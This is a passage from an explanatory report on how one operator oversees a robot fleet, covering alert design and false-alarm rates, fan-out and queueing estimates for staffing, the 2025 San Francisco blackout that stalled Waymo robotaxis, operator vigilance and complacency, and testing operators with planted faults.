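A robot that falls steadily further behind can set off a new alert every minute. Wilkins and colleagues call these cascading alerts. To avoid them, the software compares the new situation with the one last reported to the user, and alerts her again only when the difference matters. In the example fleet, the software might report a robot when its slack falls below 15 minutes and again when the forecast changes from "late" to "will miss a vital inspection", but not in between. It also takes into account the age of the last alert, since she may have forgotten one from several hours ago.

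Some of the most useful alerts concern things that didn't happen. The military system reported when a unit's position was unknown and when enemy activity expected under the plan was absent. The equivalent for the inspection fleet is an alert that an inspection should have ended five minutes ago but no image has arrived.

Military experts judged fewer than 10% of the system's alerts to be unwanted. By comparison, Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. The 10% figure is encouraging, but it covers only the alerts the system sent. A system that rarely alerts anyone could score as well while missing most problems, so a company also needs to count the problems the system missed.

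### The arithmetic of false alarms

Robots report most exceptions themselves, because they can detect when they are stuck. Other problems need a separate check, for example when a robot's camera slips out of line and it keeps photographing the wrong gauge. Suppose the software checks each of the twenty robots once a minute, or 20 × 480 = 9,600 checks in an eight-hour shift, and two of those checks involve a real problem that the robot hasn't reported. These two are in addition to the 40 exceptions that the robots do report.

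If two of 9,600 checks involve a real problem and each check detects a real problem 95% of the time, the operator gets 1.9 true alerts on average. If 1% of the other 9,598 checks raise a false alarm, the operator also gets about 96 false alerts. Only 1.9 of about 98 alerts, or just under 2%, are then real, even though the checks are right 99% of the time, because real problems are so rare.

| False alarms per check | False alerts per shift | Share of alerts that are real |
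|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.6 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 66% |

Improving the detection rate hardly changes this. Even if the software detected both problems every time, only 2% of alerts would be real at a 1% false-alarm rate. Dismissing 96 false alerts at 30 seconds each would take 48 minutes, a tenth of the shift.

More seriously, false alerts teach the operator to ignore alerts. If 98 of every 100 are false, dismissing each one without looking is nearly always the right guess, so she will probably dismiss the real ones too. Even one mistake can have a lasting effect on trust. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes an experiment in which people who had seen a robot make an error kept rating it as less reliable even when it made no more errors, and their ratings recovered only slowly.

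The software can cut false alarms by waiting for a second failed check before it alerts anyone, which delays the alert by a minute. If false alarms are independent, the chance of two in a row is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which brings the share of real alerts to about two thirds. But false alarms often aren't independent, because a reflection that makes the camera check fail at 10:00 will probably still be there at 10:01. Combining different kinds of evidence works better in such cases, for instance by alerting only when the image looks wrong and the robot's position also disagrees with the map.

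A stricter threshold also makes the software miss more real problems. If reaching a 0.01% false-alarm rate lowers detection from 95% to 70%, the software misses three problems every five shifts. That may be acceptable for a misaligned camera, which means repeating a few inspections. It would not be acceptable when a robot may have hit somebody, because catching one real case is worth 20 unnecessary looks at a pallet. The company should therefore set the threshold separately for each kind of problem.

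The arithmetic also depends on every alert reaching the operator. A robot that can check a suspected problem itself, for example by taking a second picture from another angle, should do so first and alert the operator only if the problem persists.

### Grouping and ranking

If a radio mast fails and twenty robots lose contact within seconds, the software should combine the twenty alerts into one, such as "20 robots lost contact at 10:14", so that they don't hide everything else on the screen. The alert shouldn't name the mast as the cause without evidence, because the operator may then stop looking for another explanation.

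Pilots in the FleetScape study suggested grouping drones by the building they were inspecting and giving each group a colour. This would suit the example site, where the same wet floor or closed aisle tends to affect all the robots in a hall. But grouping can hide the robot that most needs attention. If nineteen of the silent robots are parked safely and the other was in front of an emergency exit when it went silent, that robot needs its own alert.

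Alerts about immediate danger to people come first. Below those, the software can rank requests by the latest moment at which the operator can start on them and still succeed. Suppose it is 10:02, three robots are waiting, and each will take her 6 minutes:

- Robot 4 has been waiting at a hose since 10:00 and had 40 minutes of slack when it stopped. She can start as late as 10:34.
- Robot 9 reported at 10:01 that its battery will be flat at 10:26. Its charger is four and a half minutes away, so she has to start by about 10:15.
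- Robot 15 has just got stuck. It has a vital inspection due at 10:20 and needs 8 minutes to reach and complete it, so she has to start by 10:06.

If she takes the oldest request first, she doesn't free robot 15 until 10:20, and it misses the vital inspection by 8 minutes. If she starts with robot 15, it finishes at 10:16. She deals with robot 9 next, by 10:14, in time for it to reach the charger, and then with robot 4 by 10:20, when it still has 20 minutes of slack.

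Ranking requests by time left can fail when the operator has too many to handle. A request she can no longer resolve in time has the least time left, so it would stay at the top of the list while time ran out on others. The software should move such requests down and either count the inspection as missed in the forecast or look for another robot to do it. It should also keep the request she is working on in the same place on the list.

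### What a request for help must contain

The notice from the robot in front of the emergency exit read only "waiting, path blocked". A good request lets the operator decide whether to act before she opens the camera, and then gives her what she needs to act. For that robot, it would contain:

- **Where it is and what it endangers:** stopped at 14:00 in front of an emergency exit.
- **What stopped it:** an object on the floor, probably a hose (60% confidence), with a picture and the picture's age.
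- **How long she has:** no safe delay for the exit. For the next inspection, due at 14:35, she has to ask for permission by 14:08, since approval takes 9 minutes, driving clear takes 1 and the inspection takes 17.
- **What it will do if nobody answers:** stay where it is.
- **What she can do:** ask the shift manager to approve remote driving, or send somebody to keep the exit clear.

Most of this corresponds to the three levels of the transparency model, but the deadline and the default action matter most when several robots are waiting. A robot that will drive to its charger if no one responds can wait longer than one that will stay in a doorway.

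If this request had been at the top of her list at 14:00, the operator could have left the other robot and called the manager at once. Even with the nine-minute checklist, she would have had permission at about 14:09, and the exit would have been clear a minute later, two minutes before the worker ran toward it.

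## Working out how many robots one operator can oversee

A clear request for help still has to wait if the operator is busy with another robot. The wait depends on how many robots she oversees, how often they need her and how long each exception takes, so a company can estimate it before deciding on staffing.

### The fan-out formula

The best-known estimate is fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall developed it at Brigham Young University in the early 2000s. It uses neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator takes to deal with one robot that needs attention.

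fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While one robot works alone, the operator can deal with others until the first one needs her again. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots she can handle, and adding 1 counts the first robot. A robot in the example fleet works for 240 minutes between exceptions, and each exception takes 6 minutes, so the fan-out is 240/6 + 1 = 41 robots. The company has only 20, so it might conclude that it could double the fleet without hiring anyone.

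But she could handle 41 robots only if each exception began just as she finished the last one. In practice, exceptions overlap and robots have to wait. With 41 robots, she would also have no time for anything else, such as reading the forecast or deciding which inspections to drop.

In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied how many drones one person could control, corrected the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time:

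fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They counted the time a vehicle waits in the queue, the time the operator needs to reorient herself when she switches vehicles, and the time before she notices that a vehicle needs her. If the robots in the example fleet wait in the queue for 6 minutes on average, and nothing else delays them, the number of robots one operator can oversee falls from 41 to 240/12 + 1 = 21.

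The correction is rough because it counts each minute a robot waits in the queue as a minute of the operator's time, although she is spending that minute on another robot. The company also needs a model of the queue to estimate the waiting time, which depends on the size of the fleet.

### Waiting for a busy operator

In the simplest model, exceptions arrive randomly and independently at a constant average rate. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. The operator handles exceptions in the order they arrive, starts on the next one as soon as she is free, and has no other work.

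Twenty robots produce one exception every 12 minutes on average. Each exception takes the operator 6 minutes to handle, so she is busy half the time. If *b* is the share of time she is busy, the average wait before she starts on a request is 6 × *b*/(1 − *b*) minutes. For 20 robots, that wait is 6 minutes, so an exception stops a robot for 12 minutes in total, on average.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before she starts |
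|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 18 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 41 | More than 100% | Keeps growing |

An operator who is busy half the time can look underused, and a manager might give her ten more robots. This would increase the number of robots she oversees by 50%, but each robot that needed her would wait three times as long on average.

Some requests also wait much longer than the average. With 20 robots, half the requests don't wait at all, but about four of the 40 in a shift wait more than 20 minutes. A robot with 48 minutes of slack can usually wait that long, but one in front of an emergency exit can't, so urgent requests should go to the front of the queue.

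A second operator cuts the average wait from 6 minutes to about 24 seconds if both can help any robot. If each oversees ten separate robots, the average wait is 2 minutes, because one operator may be idle while the other has a queue. When operators share the robots, however, both may respond to the same request, or each may assume that the other has it. The screen must therefore show who has taken each request, and one of the two should remain responsible for the plan.

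Small changes to the assumptions have a large effect on the average wait. If every exception took exactly 6 minutes, the average wait with one operator would be 3 minutes, because no long case would hold up the rest. If she instead needed an extra minute to reorient herself each time, which a better display might prevent, the average wait would be 9.8 minutes.

The model also overstates the wait, because a robot that has already stopped can't run into another exception. Correcting for this lowers the average wait for 20 robots to about 4.7 minutes. With 41 robots, the queue would no longer grow forever, but the operator would be busy 90% of the time and a robot would wait 28 minutes on average. With two exceptions a shift, each robot would lose roughly 45 minutes more than it does now, which is nearly all its slack.

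The assumption most likely to cause serious trouble is that exceptions are independent. Suppose all 20 robots request help at the same moment and each request takes 6 minutes to handle. With one operator, the first robot waits 0 minutes, the next 6, and the last 114, for an average of 57. With two operators, the average is 27 minutes and the last pair waits 54. To start on every robot within ten minutes, the company would need ten operators, although the work on an ordinary day would occupy only about half of one operator's time.

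It is easier to reduce the number of decisions the operator has to make. If the lights fail in a hall and every robot there requests permission to continue in the dark, the operator should be able to answer once for all of them. Waymo had no equivalent for its robotaxis when the traffic lights failed in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the intersection until an agent answers.

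Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above usual and agents took longer to answer them. Some of the cars waiting for answers stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or recalling them to the depot. It resumed most of the service the next day.

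Most crossings went well. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The policy was reasonable for each car on its own, but it gave hundreds of cars the same reason to request help at once.

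The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area during those 11 hours. Waymo said that not all of them involved dark signals, since the count includes stops for ordinary traffic, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some accounts of the later city hearing misreported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, correctly described them as stoppages.

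Emergency services also had to wait. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

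The filing describes three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department:

- At 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews.
- A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that the city had dispatched at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
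- At 5:43 p.m., a dispatcher called about a car that was fully blocking a street near a working fire and holding up a fire crew. Ten minutes later the dispatcher was still on hold.

City records contain 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks the real numbers were higher, because its staff were too busy to record everything. It also cautions that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's.

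Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thinks Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. The timeline mostly supports him. Waymo had known for five hours that traffic signals were out when requests for help surged, and had begun recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power. After the surge, it took another 55 minutes to suspend the service.

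But suspending the service at 5 p.m. wouldn't have cleared the streets at once. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because cars already on the road still had to cross intersections on the way back. The company needed to act before the queue formed.

Waymo's handling of the queue may have made matters worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests could cause delays to escalate beyond what a shortage of agents would explain. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car first achieves nothing, because it can't move until the car in front does. Waymo hasn't confirmed this explanation.

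The city's supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. Waymo's incident response manager took full responsibility for the communication gaps, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A company spokesperson told KQED that roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved two more. The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) put the total at 63 or more. The city's earlier filing counted at least four incidents in which first responders had moved cars. The difference matters to the city because each car that first responders moved took a crew away from an emergency.

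Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. It can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmation requests. At the hearing, it also described more training for hotline staff, a triage system for operational problems and better staffing during major incidents.

Marking the region probably helps most in a blackout, since it keeps requests out of the queue. After an earthquake or a flood, though, the cars might all request help for some other reason, and the company would have to rely on early warning and extra staff. Waymo told the supervisors that it can add agents to match demand, but it wouldn't say how many it had added for surges. It also didn't commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices.

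A California law, AB 1777, gave driverless car companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. According to CPUC (2026), the state's regulator of passenger services, Waymo also submitted more information in May about rider safety during operational disruptions, at the request of the regulator's staff. The phone requirement is the more useful model for a robot fleet because it limits waiting time and leaves staffing to the company.

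Emergency calls should also have their own staff. In June 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers called the same hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. In the example fleet, someone who smells gas and needs a robot moved shouldn't have to rely on an operator who is also overseeing 20 robots.

### Why a ratio isn't enough

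Waymo had roughly 70 agents on duty for its 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. That figure included its Event Response Team, which coordinates with emergency services and deals with the aftermath of collisions, so fewer than 70 people may have been available to handle routine requests from the cars.

Whether 70 agents are enough depends largely on how often the cars need help, which Waymo wouldn't tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars needs an answer once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. The cars would then keep 25 agents busy on average, and 70 would be plenty. If a blackout made 800 of the cars need an answer every five minutes, those cars would keep 80 agents busy and the rest of the fleet would need another 18. The 70 agents would then be too few, even though the ratio of cars to agents hadn't changed.

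The fleet has since grown to roughly 4,000 cars as of October 2026, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Stumpf also cites a report, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. If 70 agents were still on duty in October, each would have had about 57 cars, up from 43 in February. Keeping February's ratio for 20,000 cars would take about 470 agents.

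Waymo might reasonably need fewer than that on an ordinary day, because a large pool of agents copes better with chance variation. Robots wait less, for example, when two operators share 20 of them than when each operator has ten. A large pool helps much less when many cars need help for the same reason, and a single blackout can stop more cars in a city with more robotaxis.

Ratios from different jobs are even harder to compare. A Waymo agent can serve far more vehicles than the 5 to 10 drones that were practical for a pilot in the FleetScape study. The example fleet's operator has a job somewhere between those two.

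A legal cap would have the same weakness. If regulators limited how many drones one flight coordinator may oversee under Part 108, the draft US drone rule, they would rule out the most careless staffing, but a company that complied might still be unable to cope if all of a coordinator's drones needed help at once.

To judge its staffing, the example company should measure how many requests arrive in its worst hours, how long they take to resolve and how long the slowest 5% wait. It should also list the events that could stop many robots at once, such as a failed radio mast, a wet floor or a fire alarm, and rehearse at least one of them. Then it can decide how many requests can be waiting before it stops sending robots out. For example, if five requests are waiting, the fleet software could hold any robot still at its dock. This delays some inspections but keeps more robots from joining the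 queue.

### Choosing which robot to help first

Ranking requests by the latest time the operator can start on them works well when she has time to help every robot. In a surge she doesn't, and somebody has to decide which robots will wait too long. The operator can choose among three or four robots herself, but reading 20 requests takes time she could spend resolving them.

If each of 20 robots can be in ten different states, the fleet has 10²⁰ possible states, far too many for software to work out the best choice for each one. The Whittle index avoids this problem by considering each robot separately. The software applies a hypothetical penalty to every minute of the operator's attention. For each state a robot can be in, it finds the penalty at which helping the robot and leaving it alone would be equally good. That penalty is the robot's index in that state, and the operator goes to the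 robot with the highest current index. For this fleet, the software has to calculate 200 indices, ten for each robot.

In a simplified case, robots 3 and 8 are both stuck, and the operator would need 6 minutes on average to free either one. Without her help, robot 3 would free itself after 30 minutes on average, and robot 8 after 10. Helping robot 3 saves 24 minutes of delay, or 4 minutes for each minute of her time. Helping robot 8 saves only 4 minutes, or about 0.7 for each minute of her time, so she should start with robot 3. But if robot 8 is on its way to a vital inspection and the company counts each minute of its delay as ten, its figure rises to 6.7 and she should help it first.

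The method works only if the problem is "indexable", meaning that as the penalty for using the operator's attention rises, the set of states in which it is best to leave a robot alone grows and never loses a state. Dahiya (2023), in *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets*, derived conditions for this that engineers can check one robot state at a time. He applied them to two patterns of failure that are common in supervised fleets. In his simulations, the index gave nearly optimal results for small fleets, the only ones for which the true optimum can be computed, and outperformed other methods that can handle large fleets.

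The index also requires estimates of how often robots fail and how quickly they recover with and without help. A company with a year of records can probably provide these estimates, but one with a new fleet can't, so the fleet could learn from its operator's choices instead.

In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) studied an operator who can drive one robot at a time while the others drive themselves, not always well. They first observed which robot people chose to drive when they had only four and could follow them all. From these choices, their software learned to score each robot based on its state. With more robots, the software switched the operator to the highest-scoring one.

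The researchers assumed that the probability of a person choosing robot *i* is e^(score of *i*) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all the robots. If three robots have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the person would choose them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The scores therefore describe a preference between robots. A simpler method would classify states by whether the person stepped in, but it would count a robot that needed help as fine whenever the person was busy with one in worse trouble.

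Swamy and colleagues first tested the learned scores in a simulation with 12 robots and an artificial operator whose true preferences they knew. The scores picked the same robot as those preferences 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler method. Twelve people then each guided 12 simulated robots past hazards in a video game. They did significantly better when the software chose the robot for them than when they chose for themselves. They also rated the task easier, at 4.5 out of 7 instead of 2.9. They felt more successful too, but that difference mostly disappeared once they had seen their scores.

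In a pilot study, the software only highlighted the robot it recommended and left the choice to the person. People tended to find this confusing and preferred automatic switching. Automatic switching may suit a game, but the operator of the example fleet shouldn't lose her view of a robot while she is backing it out of a doorway. The software should wait to switch until she has finished, unless the next request involves danger to people.

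The evidence from real robots is limited. In five one-minute laboratory trials, one of the researchers drove laps with up to three small robots and again did better with the software's help. The method also copies the operator's judgement, including her mistakes. If she habitually helps the robot with the clearest camera picture first, the software will learn to do the same.

Learned scores and the Whittle index both value each robot separately, which is a more serious weakness. When robotaxis block each other on a street, or one stuck robot holds up three others in an aisle, the value of helping one robot depends on the others. The software could correct for this by adding the delays of all the blocked robots to the index of the one in front.

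Treating robots separately also fails when somebody has to walk to them. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) considers farm robots that get stuck on fallen plants, which no remote operator can clear. Each rescue changes how far the person is from the other robots. Suppose one stuck robot is 5 minutes' walk to the west, and two others are 6 and 7 minutes' walk to the east. If the person goes to the nearest robot first, the three robots wait a total of 38 minutes for somebody to arrive, not counting repairs, compared with 32 minutes if the person goes east first.

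Ji and colleagues' software plans a whole route for the person rescuing stuck robots, comparing how much farther each robot could travel if rescued with the time needed to walk to it. It revises the route as robots move or get stuck. On a simulated farm, the task was finished sooner and the person spent less time working than with simpler methods. The example company could use the same approach to send out its field staff when a radio mast fails and robots don't reconnect.

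## Keeping operators ready and testing that they are

The queue calculations assume that the operator starts on each request as soon as she is free and knows how to handle it. Near the end of a quiet night shift, both assumptions may be wrong. Her attention may have faded because nothing has happened for an hour, or she may have stopped checking the software because it is nearly always right. Even if she is wide awake, she may be slow to take over because she hasn't practised for months or hasn't followed what led up to the problem. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

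### Fading attention

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before missing too many. The psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated the job with a blank clock face, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved one step every second and, twelve times in each half-hour, jumped two steps at once. Participants watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last, so most of the decline came by the second half-hour.

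In Mackworth's experiment, people watched a clock with no alarm to alert them, so his result applies mainly to the problems that no robot reports, such as a slipped camera. There are about two of these per shift. The result is less relevant when a robot stops at a hose, because the robot sends a request.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), by Mary Cummings and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to the fleet operator's job. Each participant supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, and the vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time on average, and four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best performer, who scored only 1% below the best, regularly switched between the screen and other things. A company that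 judged operators by how long they looked at the screen would therefore misjudge some of its best ones.

The example fleet's operator spends half her time on exceptions, so she is probably too busy to get this bored. But if better software cut these to four a shift, they would come about two hours apart, four times the longest interval that Cummings and colleagues tested.

### Trusting software that is usually right

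Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied overreliance on automation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In a simple flight simulation, participants kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any fault the software missed. The software corrected a constant share of the faults for some participants, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and switched between those two rates every ten minutes for the others.

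People noticed about 33% of the software's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. Whether the constant rate was high or low made little difference, which is surprising because the less reliable software missed almost half the faults. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly every failure. Overreliance in this experiment depended on having other work to do, so a fleet operator is most at risk of it when she is busy, while her attention is more likely to fade when she has little to do.

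Neville Moray, another psychologist, objected to calling this complacency. A person with three tasks can't watch everything at once, and checking less often on whatever rarely goes wrong may be the best strategy available. That is a good reason not to blame the operator, but she still misses the fault.

### Losing understanding and skill

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. They compared five levels of control, ranging from people deciding everything to the program deciding everything. At the levels in between, the program made suggestions, or people could approve or veto its choices. Then the program failed and people had to continue without it.

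People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They still perceived the information in front of them but understood less of what it meant. The loss was smaller at the intermediate levels of automation, where people still took part in decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people process information passively when they only watch a program decide. If so, telling operators to concentrate harder won't prevent the loss.

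That experiment was too short for skills to decay. Stephen Casner and colleagues studied longer-term loss in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots' manual control was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next step and recognizing instrument failures. Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to fade, but these results suggest that a fleet operator should spend less time practicing manual control and more time practicing how to work out what has gone wrong.

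Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As automation did more, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the example fleet, software that only forecasts a late inspection is therefore safer than software that reassigns the inspection by itself. The company may still want software that reassigns inspections, but it should test its operators hardest on the decisions that the software normally makes.

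### From the laboratory to the control room

Most of these experiments used people who had little experience of the task, worked for a few hours at most, and ran no risk of hurting anybody. Professional operators may do better because they have training, alarms and colleagues, but they also work longer shifts and see far fewer faults, which probably worsens their performance.

Making a target rare is enough to make people miss it much more often. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in pictures of cluttered objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same kind of effect in newly trained airport screeners, so the effect isn't limited to students in a laboratory.

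The FleetScape and Cranfield studies from 2026 are too short to show what happens late in a shift. The older results are good evidence of whether performance will rise or fall but poor evidence of how much, so a company that wants to know its own miss rate has to measure it.

### Breaks, other work and practice

Mackworth also found that people's detection did not decline when they alternated half an hour at the clock with half an hour away from it. Few employers would pay for that much rest, but operators could take turns supervising the fleet and doing other work.

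Remote assistance companies schedule their operators differently. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Senator Markey that its agents take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Interiano wrote that Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, with lunch and other breaks away from the desk. Neither letter supports its schedule with measurements of attention. In a 2003 review, *Shift Work, Safety and Productivity*, Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker estimated, mainly from industrial accidents and injuries, that risk was about a quarter higher on 12-hour shifts than on 8-hour ones, and about 30% higher at night than in the morning. Supervising trucks from a desk is different work, but a company that uses 12-hour night shifts should have to show that its operators can cope with them.

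Breaks are easier to arrange with a pool of operators. Waymo's agents can log out when they are tired, and the system sends their requests to somebody else. The example fleet has one operator, so each break requires a relief operator who knows which robots are in trouble and the status of the plan. May Mobility's pattern would give her five or six breaks in an 8-hour shift, with a handover at the start and end of each.

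Giving a bored operator something else to do is cheaper, but it may distract her from the fleet. Dahiya tested this with 39 people, none of whom had used a robot monitoring interface before. They watched camera feeds from either four or nine robots and reported any that stopped, circled on the spot or turned from side to side. Each person worked for two minutes without interruptions, two minutes while answering questions about a possibly faulty robot, and two minutes while copying out messages for a colleague.

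Neither kind of interruption significantly changed the share of faults people reported or how fast they reported them. The number of robots mattered much more. But people found the work harder when they had to type messages than when they were asked questions about robots. They also found it harder to return to the robots after a message, by an average of 3.2 points on a 20-point scale.

The finding that interruptions did not harm performance is weaker than it sounds. If a robot failed while somebody was typing, Dahiya started the response clock only when that person returned to the robots. That is reasonable for measuring how well people monitor, but a real robot stuck in a doorway would have been waiting the whole time. The robots were also faulty about 29.5% of the time, so on average two or three of the nine needed help at any moment, which was too often for anyone to get bored.

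The example company could reasonably give its operator extra work in quiet hours if the work is about the fleet and she can drop it at once. She could check a sample of inspection images, for instance, which might reveal that a camera has slipped. Typing up maintenance orders would be unsuitable during those hours, but she can do it while the relief operator is at the desk.

Practice in simulation has stronger evidence behind it when it includes software failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained people to manage a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with a program that diagnosed faults. Some trainees experienced wrong diagnoses during training, and the rest were only warned that they could happen. The first group checked the program's later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

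In a useful drill for the example fleet, the operator would review a recorded exception with the software's suggestion hidden, then say what happened and what she would do. She would then see a suggestion, which should sometimes be wrong. May Mobility already builds training simulations from sessions that its agents could have handled better. Such simulations are worth keeping even after engineers fix the cause of an exception, because operators get less practice on the job as exceptions become rarer.

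### Planting faults

The company can't wait for real faults to find out whether the training worked. There are too few of them, and nobody may notice the ones the operator misses. Airports have long dealt with this by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. A robot fleet can do something similar:

1. Somebody who doesn't work at the console chooses realistic faults from the company's records and from the list of hazards it leaves to the operator.
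2. The software shows a simulated robot among the real ones, using recorded or simulated data. Commands to it go to a simulator. Putting a false fault on a real robot's display would hide that robot's true condition, and the operator might send it a dangerous command.
3. The robot numbers change between shifts, so that she can't learn which robot is simulated.
4. The software draws the time of each fault at random, including the last hour of the shift. The operator knows that tests happen but not when.
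5. A test supervisor ends the test if a real emergency occurs, and intercepts any call that would send somebody out to the simulated robot.

The supervisor should record every cancelled test. Otherwise, cancelling them in busy periods would leave only the easy results.

Requests for help are the easiest faults to plant, but they test only whether the operator answers requests. Each of the three problems needs its own test:

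| Problem | What to plant | What a good operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | A frozen camera picture late in a quiet shift | Notices without an alert and checks on the robot |
| Overreliance | A confident but wrong label after many correct ones, such as "hose" for a person's arm | Looks at the picture and keeps the robot still |
| Lost understanding or skill | A robot that the software can't free, with no suggestion offered | Works out the cause and chooses a safe way to free it |

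The company should then measure the share of planted faults the operator notices, how long she takes to reach a correct decision, and how often she halts a robot that could safely have carried on. Decision time is counted from when the evidence first appears on her screen, even if she is busy with another robot. If needless stops weren't counted, an operator who stopped every robot at the first oddity would get a perfect score but ruin the plan. Planting some harmless oddities, such as a moving shadow, makes needless stops easier to count.

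### What 60 faults can prove

Suppose the operator catches all 60 planted faults. If the faults were independent and her true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The 95% upper bound on her miss rate is therefore still about 5%. With no misses, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of faults.

| Missed out of 60 | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
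|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 5% | 12.4% |

At a 5% miss rate, an operator who faces two unreported problems a shift would miss one every ten shifts on average. The company can accept that for slipped cameras but not for people in danger. To lower the upper bound on her miss rate to 1%, she would have to catch 299 faults in a row, which would take well over a year at one fault a shift. The robots' own safety functions should handle any hazard that requires such a low miss rate.

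Independent test results are hard to get. Planting ten faults in each of six shifts would be quick, but a tired operator might miss several on the same day. If results from the same shift had a correlation of 0.2, the 60 faults would give only as much information as about 21 independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate would rise to about 13%, even with no misses observed. Faults would also be less rare, and Wolfe's results suggest that operators would then catch a larger share of them than in normal work. Planting one fault a shift takes longer but gives a more realistic result. If three operators share the 60 faults equally and miss none, the upper bound is still about 5% for the group but about 14% for each operator.

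The company can also use the same 60 results to judge her speed. If she catches every fault, it can be about 95% confident that at least 95% of such faults would take her no longer than her slowest recorded time. It can therefore compare that time with the time the hazard allows. This works only if the faults are similar, since a slipped camera and a blocked exit don't require the same speed.

### What to log and when to cut back

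For each planted fault and each real exception, the log should contain:

- when the evidence appeared, when the operator first looked at it and when she sent each command
- what her screen showed at the time, including the software's suggestion and how old the data were
- how many other requests were waiting, how long she had been on shift and when she last took a break
- whether her decision was correct, and whether somebody who didn't know the outcome agrees
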